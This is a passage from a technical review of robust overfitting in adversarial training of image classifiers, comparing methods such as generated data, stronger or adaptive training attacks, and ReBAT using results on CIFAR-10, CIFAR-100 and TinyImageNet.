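Much of the benefit of adding generated images can come from the generator's own training data. On TinyImageNet, a set of small images taken from ImageNet, robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images. It rose to 23.40% with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and to 31.30% with images from one trained on all of ImageNet.

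*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models in another way, by aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across settings and datasets.

### Why more data changes the balance

Wang, Pang and colleagues found that with 20 million generated images, training for longer kept improving the model. They attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity. Their best result on CIFAR-10, 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, came from a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images. Greater fitting ability was an advantage in that setting, which seems to conflict with the advice to limit fitting.

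The conflict disappears if the harm comes from memorising particular images. With 50,000 training images, a strong trainer can lower its loss by memorising each one. With millions, memorising takes far more capacity, as Li and Li's theorem implies, so learning patterns that apply to many images becomes the easier way to lower the loss. The right limit on fitting therefore depends on how much there is to learn from the data. A larger network can have a higher peak even without extra data, but it needs extra data to keep improving over a long training run.

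The runs with generated images also finished at a low learning rate, against an attack of the usual radius, but did not overfit. The imbalance account of Wang and colleagues therefore needs some adjustment. A low rate is harmful only if the dataset is small enough to memorise.

The false mapping also has to be a form of memorisation. Probably, the model can maintain it only around individual photographs, and having many real or generated cats nearby makes this too difficult. If fitting attacked dogs taught the model a general rule that cat patterns mean "dog", millions more attacked dogs should have the same effect.

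Repetition alone does not explain the harm either. In the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million generated images, the original images made up a fifth of each epoch, so the model trained on each of them about 480 times. Robust accuracy did not fall in that run, although it began to fall before epoch 100 in the plain 400-epoch run, when the model had trained on each original image fewer than 100 times. The generated images filled the other four-fifths of each epoch, and the model trained on each of them only about five times. They seem to prevent the model from memorising the original images in a way that harms its robustness on other images.

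### How to divide a budget between model and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how large a network should be for a given amount of computation. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and with few exceptions the networks saw each image once. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss is

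$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term is the loss due to a network that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too little data. E′ remains however large both become. B′ and E′ also depend on the quality of the images.

If the second term is much larger than the first, a bigger network hardly helps, so extra computation is best used to reduce both together. With good images, one fit implies that a hundredfold increase in computation should go into a network about 13 times larger and 7 times as much data, while another fit implies an almost equal split. With the poorest images, the first fit implies a network 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much data, because more images of that quality add little.

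By this standard, the 267-million-weight network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-weight network on more images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a percentage point higher than the larger network. Their largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% natural accuracy. In 2024 it set a new record on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack.

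The formula applies when new images are plentiful. It does not describe robust overfitting, since a network that sees each image only once has little opportunity to memorise it. The exponents also come from only one family of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues leave to future work a test on ImageNet with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. They found that computation in their runs was about 7,800 times the product of weights and images, whereas ordinary language-model training is usually estimated at 6 times the product of weights and tokens. The recommended sizes therefore cannot simply be carried over to language models.

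### Images that no longer match their labels

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect data and unlimited computation. To find out why, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best model. Assuming they would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

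Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The agreement with the formula may be partly luck, because the study had only three participants, all from the team, and they also misclassified some of the unaltered images.

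Still, the finding gives the label-noise explanation a more literal basis. An attack of 8/255 on an ordinary network usually leaves a dog looking like a dog. A very robust network resists such changes, so to succeed, the attack must also alter what people see. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks used in training can also produce such images. A model trained to fit the original labels of those images learns wrong answers, and a stronger attack would presumably create more such images.

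## Changing the strength of the training attack

The remedies covered so far mostly keep the attack unchanged and either limit what the model can fit or give it more to learn. If robust overfitting comes from an imbalance between fitting capacity and attack strength, strengthening the attack should help too. Researchers were already varying attack strength before Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in 2020, but the early methods started with a weaker attack than usual and built up to the standard one.

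### Attacks that start weak

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) argued in *Curriculum Adversarial Training* that a model trained against a strong attack from the start seems to overfit to that attack. Mądry and colleagues had used 7 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST throughout training. The curriculum starts with fewer steps and adds more once the model is accurate against the current attack, up to a limit chosen in advance.

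The number of steps is a crude measure of strength, because seven steps may nearly reach the worst perturbation of one image and fall well short on another. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, a paper first presented in 2019, instead measure how close the attack has come to a maximum. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current perturbation δ, the most that the loss could still rise within the radius, judging by that gradient alone, is

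$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1-\delta^{\top}g$$

A pixel value adds nothing to this total if it is already at the limit its gradient points towards, and it adds 2ε|g<sub>i</sub>| if it is at the opposite limit. When the total is zero, following the gradient cannot improve the attack any further. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that well-converged attacks are essential for robustness late in training, but unnecessary and possibly harmful early on. Their method therefore requires better convergence as training goes on.

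*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why a strong attack could do harm early in training. Its simplest example has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e<sup>θx</sup>), so training should push θ down. With a radius of 0.6, the attacker can move x between 0.4 and 1.6. The worst choice is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative. The slope of the loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at θ = 0, but it stays positive, so training still pushes θ down. With a radius of 1.2, x can range from −0.2 to 2.2. The slope is then −0.1 just below θ = 0 and 1.1 just above it, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

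The same provably happens to any linear classifier if the attack radius is large enough. The proof does not cover deep networks, but a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. During the first 2,000 updates, a larger radius meant smaller gradients, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. Late in training, a larger radius meant larger gradients instead, because a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst and make the gradient jump.

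Their remedy is to warm up the radius. In the linear version, the radius in epoch d is

$$\varepsilon(d)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,\,\varepsilon_{\text{target}}]}\!\left(\varepsilon_{\min}+(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})\,\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where D is the length of the warm-up. If ε<sub>max</sub> is above the target, the radius reaches the target early and stays there. On MNIST, with a target of 0.4, warm-up made training work over a wider range of learning rates.

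The gains in robustness on CIFAR-10 were small. The final robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 43.40% to 44.55% under a strong version of PGD that compares output scores instead of using cross-entropy. A VGG network gained almost 5 points of natural accuracy but hardly any robustness.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues also tried restarting the learning rate and the radius after epochs 100 and 150, then combining the predictions of three models, one saved at the end of each period. This raised the ResNet-18 to 49.32%, but three models trained at a constant radius reached 49.02%. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from using three models, which also triples the computation needed for each prediction.

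*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed several ways of warming up the attack. According to Wang and colleagues, it found such curricula hardly useful when robustness is measured with AutoAttack. The imbalance account suggests a likely reason: if a curriculum ends at 8/255, the trainer faces the same attack as in ordinary adversarial training once its learning rate is low.

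### A stronger attack after the learning-rate drop

Wang and colleagues used the standard attack until the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then increased the radius and the number of steps at the same time. The table gives results for a weight-averaged PreActResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255. The first row is their run with weight averaging and the standard attack.

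| Radius after the drop | PGD steps | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Natural accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Natural accuracy, final checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 10 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 83.50 | 84.94 |
| 10/255 | 12 | 50.89 | 46.13 | 80.66 | 82.48 |
| 12/255 | 15 | 50.99 | 47.66 | 78.17 | 80.25 |
| 14/255 | 17 | 50.28 | 48.53 | 73.92 | 76.70 |
| 16/255 | 20 | 49.58 | 48.53 | 69.51 | 73.11 |

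The drop in robust accuracy late in training shrinks steadily as the attack radius grows, from 6.06 points at 8/255 to 1.05 at 16/255. The best radius depends on which checkpoint one keeps. With early stopping, 12/255 gives the highest robust accuracy, but 10/255 is the better choice because it is only 0.1 points less robust and has 2.5 points more natural accuracy. For the final model, 14/255 and 16/255 give equal robust accuracy, and 14/255 is preferable because its natural accuracy is higher.

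The two answers differ because a stronger attack slows the memorising of attacked images, a benefit that grows during training but matters little at a checkpoint taken before much memorising has happened. A stronger attack also makes useful features harder to learn from the start, which lowers performance at both checkpoints. At 16/255, this harm outweighs the benefit at the best checkpoint, which is slightly less robust than with the standard attack and 14 points less accurate on unaltered images.

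Early stopping still improves robustness more than strengthening the attack does. The best checkpoint of every run, including the one with the standard attack, is more robust than the final checkpoint of any run. Strengthening the attack also looks inefficient compared with the small learning-rate drop. With the standard attack and a decay factor of 1.5, the final weight average was about 2 points more robust than the final model from the 14/255 run and nearly 6 points more accurate on unaltered images. The small drop adds no computation, while using 20 attack steps instead of 10 in the second half of training adds about 45%.

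At the best checkpoint, raising the training radius to 12/255 increased robust accuracy by 2.04 points under PGD-20 but by 1.10 points under AutoAttack, so PGD overstates the gain.

The timing of the change seems to matter. When Wang and colleagues used one radius for the whole run, overfitting increased with the radius up to about 10/255, but raising the radius only after the learning rate dropped reduced overfitting at every value they tried. They don't discuss the difference, but it may arise because the model enters the low-learning-rate phase having trained on weaker attacks, so the stronger ones are further beyond what it can fit.

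### Attacks that change what the image shows

Using a large radius from the beginning does more damage. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained models with several existing methods, first at a radius of 8/255 and again at 16/255. The table's last column uses GAMA, a gradient-based attack, at 16/255.

| Method | Training radius | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) | GAMA, 16/255 (%) |
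|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| Plain PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |

Plain PGD training at 16/255 at least made the model more robust to attacks of that size. With TRADES and AWP, the larger radius made the model less robust, even to the attacks it was trained against.

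Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of natural accuracy to the labels. An attack of 16/255 on a picture of a frog can make it look partly like a deer, yet training still uses the label "frog". They consider attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imperceptible, but the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that these attacks are not always imperceptible when the attacked model is very robust.

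Other attacks of 16/255 leave the image looking like a frog, and a robust model should resist those. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) tries to treat the two cases differently. "Oracle" means the label that a person would give. Since nobody can label every attacked image during training, the method alternates between attacks that are likely to change that label and attacks that are likely to preserve it.

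To make attacks that preserve the class, the attacker maximises cross-entropy minus a penalty for changing how the image looks. The penalty is LPIPS, a distance between images that matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. Addepalli and colleagues compute it with an adversarially trained network, because distances from the network used in earlier work did not separate attacks that preserve the class from attacks that change it. Training then moves the model's prediction on the attacked image closer to its prediction on the original.

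In the other iterations the attacker uses plain PGD, which tends to produce visible features of another class when the network is robust and the radius is large. Here the training target is a mixture:

$$\alpha\, f_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)\, f_\theta(x+\hat\delta)$$

The perturbation δ̂ comes from an attack at least as large as the largest used in training. Suppose the model assigns the original image probabilities of 0.8 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer", and the heavily attacked image 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.675 for "frog" and 0.225 for "deer", so the model may become less confident as the image changes.

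The radius also grows during training. In epoch e of T it is the larger of ε<sub>max</sub>/4 and ε<sub>max</sub>e/T. With a maximum of 16/255, the radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then reaches 8/255 halfway through and 16/255 at the end. The special treatment of labels begins at 12/255. On this schedule the attack is no stronger than the usual 8/255 for the first half of training, although Wang and colleagues describe OA-AT as using a stronger attack from the beginning.

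The learning rate declines on a cosine schedule over the same period, so the attack is strongest when the learning rate is lowest. The imbalance account supports this pairing, though Addepalli and colleagues chose the growing radius to keep training stable. They report better robustness than plain PGD, TRADES and AWP on CIFAR-10 at both 8/255 and 16/255. The method builds on TRADES with weight perturbation, which already limits fitting, so its results don't isolate the effect of the radius.

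### Fixing the loss instead of the radius

Like the earlier work on MLCAT, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, blame robust overfitting on an attack that becomes too weak as the model grows more robust. A suitable radius also depends on the network. At 40/255, training collapsed for PreActResNet-18 but worked for WideResNet-34-10. They therefore fix the loss that the attack must reach and let the radius vary from image to image:

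$$\delta=\arg\min_{\delta}\ L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ge\rho$$

The program first checks the unaltered image and leaves it as it is if its loss is already at least ρ. Otherwise, the program takes up to three PGD steps within a radius of 2/255, then up to three more within 4/255, and continues to increase the radius by 2/255 in this way. It stops as soon as the loss reaches ρ. Some images never reach ρ, so the radius has a maximum. With a maximum of 14/255, an image can need 21 steps.

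Several of the same researchers developed MLCAT, which raises the loss of well-fitted images by shifting the weights. Strength-adaptive training differs mainly in that it alters the images further instead. With a large enough maximum radius, training cannot push the loss on most attacked images much below ρ, so strengthening the attack limits how closely the model can fit them. Training failed when ρ was above 2.2, which is close to the loss of a model that gives ten classes equal probability (ln 10, or about 2.30).

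Yu, Zhou and colleagues separately tested weakening the attack on easily attacked images and strengthening it on resistant ones, using PreActResNet-18. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training attack | Natural accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.02 | 48.23 | 42.88 |
| Weaker on easy images (ρ = 1.5, maximum 8/255) | 82.97 | 45.54 | 42.77 |
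| Stronger on resistant images (ρ = 1.7, maximum 14/255) | 76.37 | 48.86 | 47.17 |
| AWP with the standard attack | 81.47 | 49.96 | 49.28 |
| AWP, stronger on resistant images (ρ = 1.7, maximum 9/255) | 79.49 | 50.67 | 49.29 |

Stopping the attack early on easy images lowered peak robustness by 2.7 points. This drop did not show up under PGD-20, where the weakened version scored slightly higher than standard training. The stronger attack raised final robust accuracy by 4.3 points but the peak by only 0.6, even though the row shows the best of 19 settings. It also lowered natural accuracy by more than 5 points. Wang and colleagues found a very similar pattern with a single larger radius. With AWP, which already suppresses most of the overfitting, the adaptive attack made no difference at the end of training.

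Yu, Zhou and colleagues also count a smaller gap between natural and robust accuracy as an improvement. In the final models, the gap under PGD-20 narrowed from 38.6 points to 22.5, but almost half of that change should not count as an improvement because it came from lower natural accuracy.

### A training radius above the test radius

A theorem in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to support training with a larger radius than the one used in testing. The paper replaces the attack on single images with an attack on the whole distribution of training data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far the data must move, on average, to turn one into the other. The attacker may move the training data by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, and may then change how often each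 image occurs, up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of γ. The second change accounts for the mismatch between a finite sample and the true distribution.

Let ℒ<sub>ε,γ</sub> be the worst training loss that such an attacker can cause. For n training examples and any σ > 0, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\varepsilon)}L(\theta,z')\Big]\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon+\sigma,\,\gamma}(\theta)$$

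holds for all weights at once with probability at least

$$1-e^{-n\gamma}\left(\frac{4}{\delta}\right)^{m}$$

Here B(z, ε) contains every allowed alteration of the example z, and δ is a small number that shrinks with σ. The exponent m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible data. The extra σ allows for the distance between a test image and a training image. If the two lie within σ of each other, an attack that moves the test image by ε keeps it within ε + σ of the training image, so training at the larger radius has already covered it.

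Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model typically has to be trained with an attack radius larger than ε to be robust at ε on test data. Their theorem shows that a larger radius is sufficient for their guarantee, but it does not rule out that a model trained at ε could be equally robust.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for CIFAR-10. They point out that natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, with an estimated dimension of about 26. But covering a 26-dimensional region takes at least 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million, balls even if each is half as wide as the region, and the theorem's balls are much smaller. With 50,000 images and their usual γ of 0.1, the probability is positive only if m is below about 3,600.

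Their experiments don't settle whether the training radius should exceed the test radius either, because every method in the main comparisons trains at 8/255. They test the finished models at 8/255, 6/255 and 4/255 and find their own the most robust each time. Answering the question requires varying the training radius while holding the test radius fixed, as Wang and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues' results favour a somewhat larger training radius after the learning-rate drop, though it clearly lowers natural accuracy.

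The practical algorithm reduces robust overfitting. On a ResNet-18, the drop from peak to final robust accuracy under PGD-10 shrank from 7.75 points to 3.36. Final accuracy rose from 45.16% to 48.58%, though peak accuracy fell from 52.91% to 51.95%. Much of the effect probably comes from how the algorithm weights the images in each batch to make the average loss as high as γ allows. If half the batch has a high loss and the other half a low one, γ = 0.1 gives the high-loss half 71% of the weight. Images that the model already fits well therefore count for less, much as when Yu, Han and colleagues removed images with small losses.

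### Changing what the attacker maximises

Attack strength also depends on the attacker's objective. BETA, the method proposed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, keeps the usual radius, but its attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class instead of cross-entropy. For a wrong class j and the correct class y, this lead, or margin, is

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

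A positive margin means that a wrong class outscores the correct one, so the model gets the image wrong. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is zero or below, no allowed attack can cause this error. Maximising the margin therefore finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, provided the maximum is exact. Gradient steps on a deep network may not reach that maximum.

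The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. Training then minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also uses this search to test trained models, and reports nearly the same robust accuracy with 30 steps and one start as AutoAttack finds with four attacks, 100 steps and five restarts.

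Training against cross-entropy attacks, the usual objective, does not by itself cause robust overfitting. It avoided robust overfitting when Wang, Pang and colleagues added millions of generated images, and when Wang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.1. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* therefore goes too far in concluding that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong objective. Changing the objective may still be one way to prevent it, since the paper reports no robust overfitting with BETA.

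BETA also changes the amount of search, not just the objective. With ten classes it runs nine searches per image, so ten steps per search take 90 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 10 for ordinary PGD. If the imbalance account is right, the extra search could prevent overfitting under any objective by making the attack stronger at the same radius. Training against cross-entropy with nine random restarts, and keeping the example with the highest loss, would take the same computation. If robust overfitting persisted in that test, the margin objective would explain why BETA prevents it.

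## The three measures combined

A smaller learning-rate drop, the bootstrapped objective and a stronger attack late in training each reduce robust overfitting when used alone. Wang and colleagues combine the first two in Rebalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT), and all three in ReBAT++. They left the stronger attack out of the main version because it often greatly reduces natural accuracy. Both versions also rely on weight averaging.

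### The procedure and its settings

For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ReBAT works as follows:

1. For the first 100 epochs, training follows the standard recipe at a learning rate of 0.1.
2. At epoch 100, the learning rate drops by a factor of 1.5, to 0.067.
3. At epoch 105, the program starts the weight average with γ = 0.999 and adds the bootstrapped term to the loss with λ = 1.
4. At epoch 150, the rate drops by a factor of 1.5 again, to 0.044, and stays there until epoch 200.

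The weight average is the finished model. ReBAT++ changes the attack to PGD-12 at 10/255 from epoch 100 and the decay factor to 1.7, which gives learning rates of 0.059 and then 0.035. A slightly larger drop in learning rate is reasonable because the trainer has to fit harder examples.

The settings differ between networks and datasets:

| Network and data | ReBAT | ReBAT++ | ReBAT with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
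| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | d = 1.5, λ = 1 | d = 1.7, λ = 1 | d = 4, λ = 2 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | d = 1.3, λ = 0.5 | d = 1.3, λ = 0.5 | d = 4, λ = 2 |
| PreActResNet-18, TinyImageNet | d = 4, λ = 2, then 10 | d = 4, λ = 2, then 10 | d = 6, λ = 1.5 |

On TinyImageNet, training lasts only 100 epochs, the learning rate drops at epochs 50 and 80, and λ rises at the second drop. ReBAT is therefore a rather different method there, combining a fairly large learning-rate drop with a strong penalty.

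### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives results for PreActResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Method | Natural, best (%) | Natural, final (%) | Robust, best (%) | Robust, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 81.61 | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| Weight averaging | 83.50 | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| KD+SWA | 84.06 | 84.48 | 49.82 | 49.37 |
| AWP | 81.11 | 80.62 | 50.09 | 49.85 |
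| MLCAT | – | – | 50.70 | 50.32 |
| ReBAT | 81.86 | 81.91 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.71 | 78.85 | 51.49 | 51.39 |

ReBAT removes the late fall in robust accuracy. Its final model has 8.9 points higher robust accuracy than the final model from plain PGD training, but 2.8 points lower accuracy on unaltered images (natural accuracy). Early stopping gives a fairer comparison. Against the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, ReBAT gains 3.7 points of robust accuracy and loses no natural accuracy. Against the best checkpoint of the weight average, it gains 1.3 points of robust accuracy and loses 1.6 points of natural accuracy.

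Wang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars, so it is hard to know how far to trust the smaller differences. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the usual variation in *Robust Alignment*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each of four established methods. AutoAttack accuracy varied by ±0.17 to ±0.37 points, depending on the method, so a gap of half a point between two single runs could easily be chance. By that standard, ReBAT's lead over AWP and KD+SWA at the end of training is probably real, but the 0.17-point difference between ReBAT and ReBAT++ is too small to interpret. ReBAT++'s 3-point loss of natural accuracy is well outside this range.

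The comparison with MLCAT has a further weakness because Wang and colleagues copied MLCAT's figures from the MLCAT paper, whose baselines differ slightly from their own. The copying also explains why MLCAT's natural accuracy is missing. When each method is measured against the plain PGD runs in its own paper, ReBAT's gain is still larger than MLCAT's, but only by 0.3 to 0.9 points, depending on the network and checkpoint.

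Wang and colleagues ran KD+SWA, temporal ensembling and AWP themselves, using the settings that the original papers recommend. They chose ReBAT's settings for this particular setup, which gave it an advantage. They published results for nine combinations of d and λ, and the one they adopted has the highest robust test accuracy at both checkpoints. If test results influenced the choice, ReBAT's figures are slightly too high.

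The fitting measurements are more direct evidence that the method works as intended. At epoch 200, the model trained with plain PGD correctly classifies more than 80% of the attacked training images, while the model trained with ReBAT classifies only 65% correctly. The robust generalisation gap under PGD shrinks from about 35 points with plain PGD training to about 9 with ReBAT. This result does not depend on treating overfitting as the sign of a stronger trainer.

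Wang and colleagues also repeated two of their false-mapping tests on ReBAT. Attacks on the model still had to add many features of the wrong class, and earlier training errors no longer correlated strongly with later errors in the reverse direction. They take this to confirm that ReBAT prevents false mappings. But ReBAT's learning rate never falls below 0.044, so the decision boundaries may never settle, as in the run at a constant rate of 0.1.

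### Time and cost

ReBAT takes 136.2 seconds per epoch, only a few seconds longer than plain PGD training. AWP takes 142.8 seconds, and MLCAT takes 353.3, about 2.6 times as long as ReBAT for similar robustness. No time is given for ReBAT++, but PGD-12 needs about 18% more passes through the network than PGD-10, so using it in the second half of training should add roughly 9% overall.

ReBAT reaches its best checkpoint at around epoch 170, compared with 110 for a plain run. Someone who would stop the plain run at epoch 110 would therefore have to train for about 60% longer with ReBAT. Wang and colleagues reply that people normally train for 200 epochs anyway and pick the best checkpoint afterwards, so ReBAT adds only a few per cent to their training time.

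### Other networks and datasets

The next table gives final natural accuracy followed by final robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both in per cent. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet results are for PreActResNet-18.

| Method | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 87.04 / 45.87 | 56.39 / 19.80 | 48.70 / 14.19 |
| KD+SWA | 88.21 / 53.55 | 58.23 / 25.65 | 50.67 / 19.51 |
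| AWP | 85.61 / 53.38 | 54.78 / 25.01 | 43.33 / 18.07 |
| MLCAT | – / 54.56 | – / 25.28 | – |
| ReBAT | 85.52 / 54.80 | 56.79 / 27.29 | 47.92 / 19.79 |
| ReBAT++ | 81.59 / 54.91 | 54.65 / 27.33 | 44.12 / 20.51 |

ReBAT does best on CIFAR-100, finishing 1.6 points ahead of KD+SWA in robust accuracy with the same d and λ as on CIFAR-10. On the larger network it is level with MLCAT. On TinyImageNet it leads KD+SWA by only 0.3 points, and KD+SWA has 2.8 points more natural accuracy. ReBAT still overfits a little there, with robust accuracy falling from 20.54% at the best checkpoint to 19.79% at the end of training. TinyImageNet is the only dataset where ReBAT++ finishes noticeably more robust than ReBAT, but its natural accuracy is again lower, by almost 4 points.

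ReBAT also improved robust accuracy on two other networks. VGG-16 overfits badly with plain PGD training, and ReBAT raised its final robust accuracy from 39.66% to 47.13%. MobileNetV2 hardly overfits, but ReBAT still raised its final robust accuracy from 45.27% to 47.35% and its best from 46.01% to 47.66%. Preventing overfitting cannot explain much of the improvement at the best checkpoint. Weight averaging probably can, since it also raised PreActResNet-18's best robust accuracy.

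### Where the gain comes from

Wang and colleagues published enough intermediate runs to show the effect of adding the parts of ReBAT one at a time. The results are again from AutoAttack, for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Best (%) | Gain (points) | Final (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 47.51 | – | 42.31 | – |
| With weight averaging | 49.89 | 2.38 | 43.83 | 1.52 |
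| Also reducing d from 10 to 1.5 | 50.81 | 0.92 | 50.58 | 6.75 |
| Also adding the bootstrapped term | 51.13 | 0.32 | 51.22 | 0.64 |

At the end of training, ReBAT is 7.39 points more robust than plain weight averaging. The smaller learning-rate drop contributes 6.75 of those points, and the bootstrapped term adds the remaining 0.64. At the best checkpoint, weight averaging accounts for about two thirds of the total gain over plain PGD.

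The bootstrapped term contributes much more when it is added first. With the usual tenfold drops, it raises final accuracy by 5.15 points, and reducing the drops afterwards adds only 2.24. Depending on the order, reducing the drops adds 2.24 or 6.75 points, and the term adds 5.15 or 0.64. The gains from using each measure alone sum to 11.90 points, but the two together gain 7.39, so their effects overlap heavily. The comparison is imperfect because the run with tenfold drops used a much larger λ.

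The first order matters more for someone deciding what to implement, because the smaller drop requires changing only one number. Once that change is made, there is only weak evidence that the bootstrapped term helps. A 0.64-point gain between two single runs is not far outside the variation expected from random starting weights alone.

### Why the two measures can replace each other

The next table shows how the decay factor and λ interact. Each cell gives final robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then final natural accuracy.

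| Decay factor | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.75 / 81.27 | 50.65 / 80.63 | 50.30 / 78.36 |
| 1.5 | 50.58 / 82.39 | 51.22 / 81.91 | 50.50 / 79.88 |
| 4 | 46.95 / 85.38 | 47.88 / 84.84 | 49.02 / 84.07 |

The best λ rises with the size of the drop, from zero for d = 1.3 to at least 4 for d = 4. Both measures limit how closely the model fits, but the bootstrapped term does so by penalising the online model for being more confident than its averaged version. This confidence gap grows with the size of the drop.

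The natural accuracies support this reading. At d = 4, raising λ from 0 to 4 increases robustness by 2 points and lowers natural accuracy by 1.3 points. At d = 1.3, the same change lowers natural accuracy by 2.9 points without improving robustness.

Best robust accuracy is much less sensitive to d and λ than final robust accuracy. Across these nine runs, best accuracy ranges from 50.31% to 51.13%, while final accuracy ranges from 46.95% to 51.22%. With d = 4 and λ = 4, for example, the best checkpoint reaches 51.00%. The choice of d and λ therefore matters little with early stopping, but it matters considerably if the final model is kept.

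The benefit of a stronger attack also overlaps with that of the other two measures. When Wang and colleagues kept d at 1.5 and raised the late attack radius to 9/255, robustness improved marginally at most and natural accuracy fell heavily. Larger radii reduced natural accuracy further. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker then dominates and the model underfits, which reverses the original imbalance. This would also explain why the stronger attack helped so much with the standard learning-rate drops but so little with d at 1.5.

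### Recovering natural accuracy with distillation

KD+SWA has the highest natural accuracy of the overfitting remedies in the main comparison, so Wang and colleagues added part of it to ReBAT. They use a single teacher, an ordinary network f<sub>ST</sub> trained on unaltered images, because the weight average already serves as a robust one:

$$(1-\lambda_{\mathrm{ST}})\,\ell_{\mathrm{BoAT}}(x,y;\theta)+\lambda_{\mathrm{ST}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_{\mathrm{ST}}(x)\big)$$

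| λ<sub>ST</sub> | Final natural accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.91 | 51.22 |
| 0.4 | 83.64 | 50.99 |
| 0.5 | 84.20 | 50.72 |
| 0.6 | 84.72 | 50.37 |

At λ<sub>ST</sub> = 0.6, ReBAT gains 2.8 points of natural accuracy and loses 0.85 points of robustness. It then beats KD+SWA by 0.2 points on natural accuracy and 1.0 on robust accuracy, without first training a robust teacher. Training the ordinary teacher adds only 16.5 seconds per epoch. This result is stronger than the headline comparison, where each method is better on one measure, and it is a much better trade-off than ReBAT++ offers.

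### Training for 500 epochs

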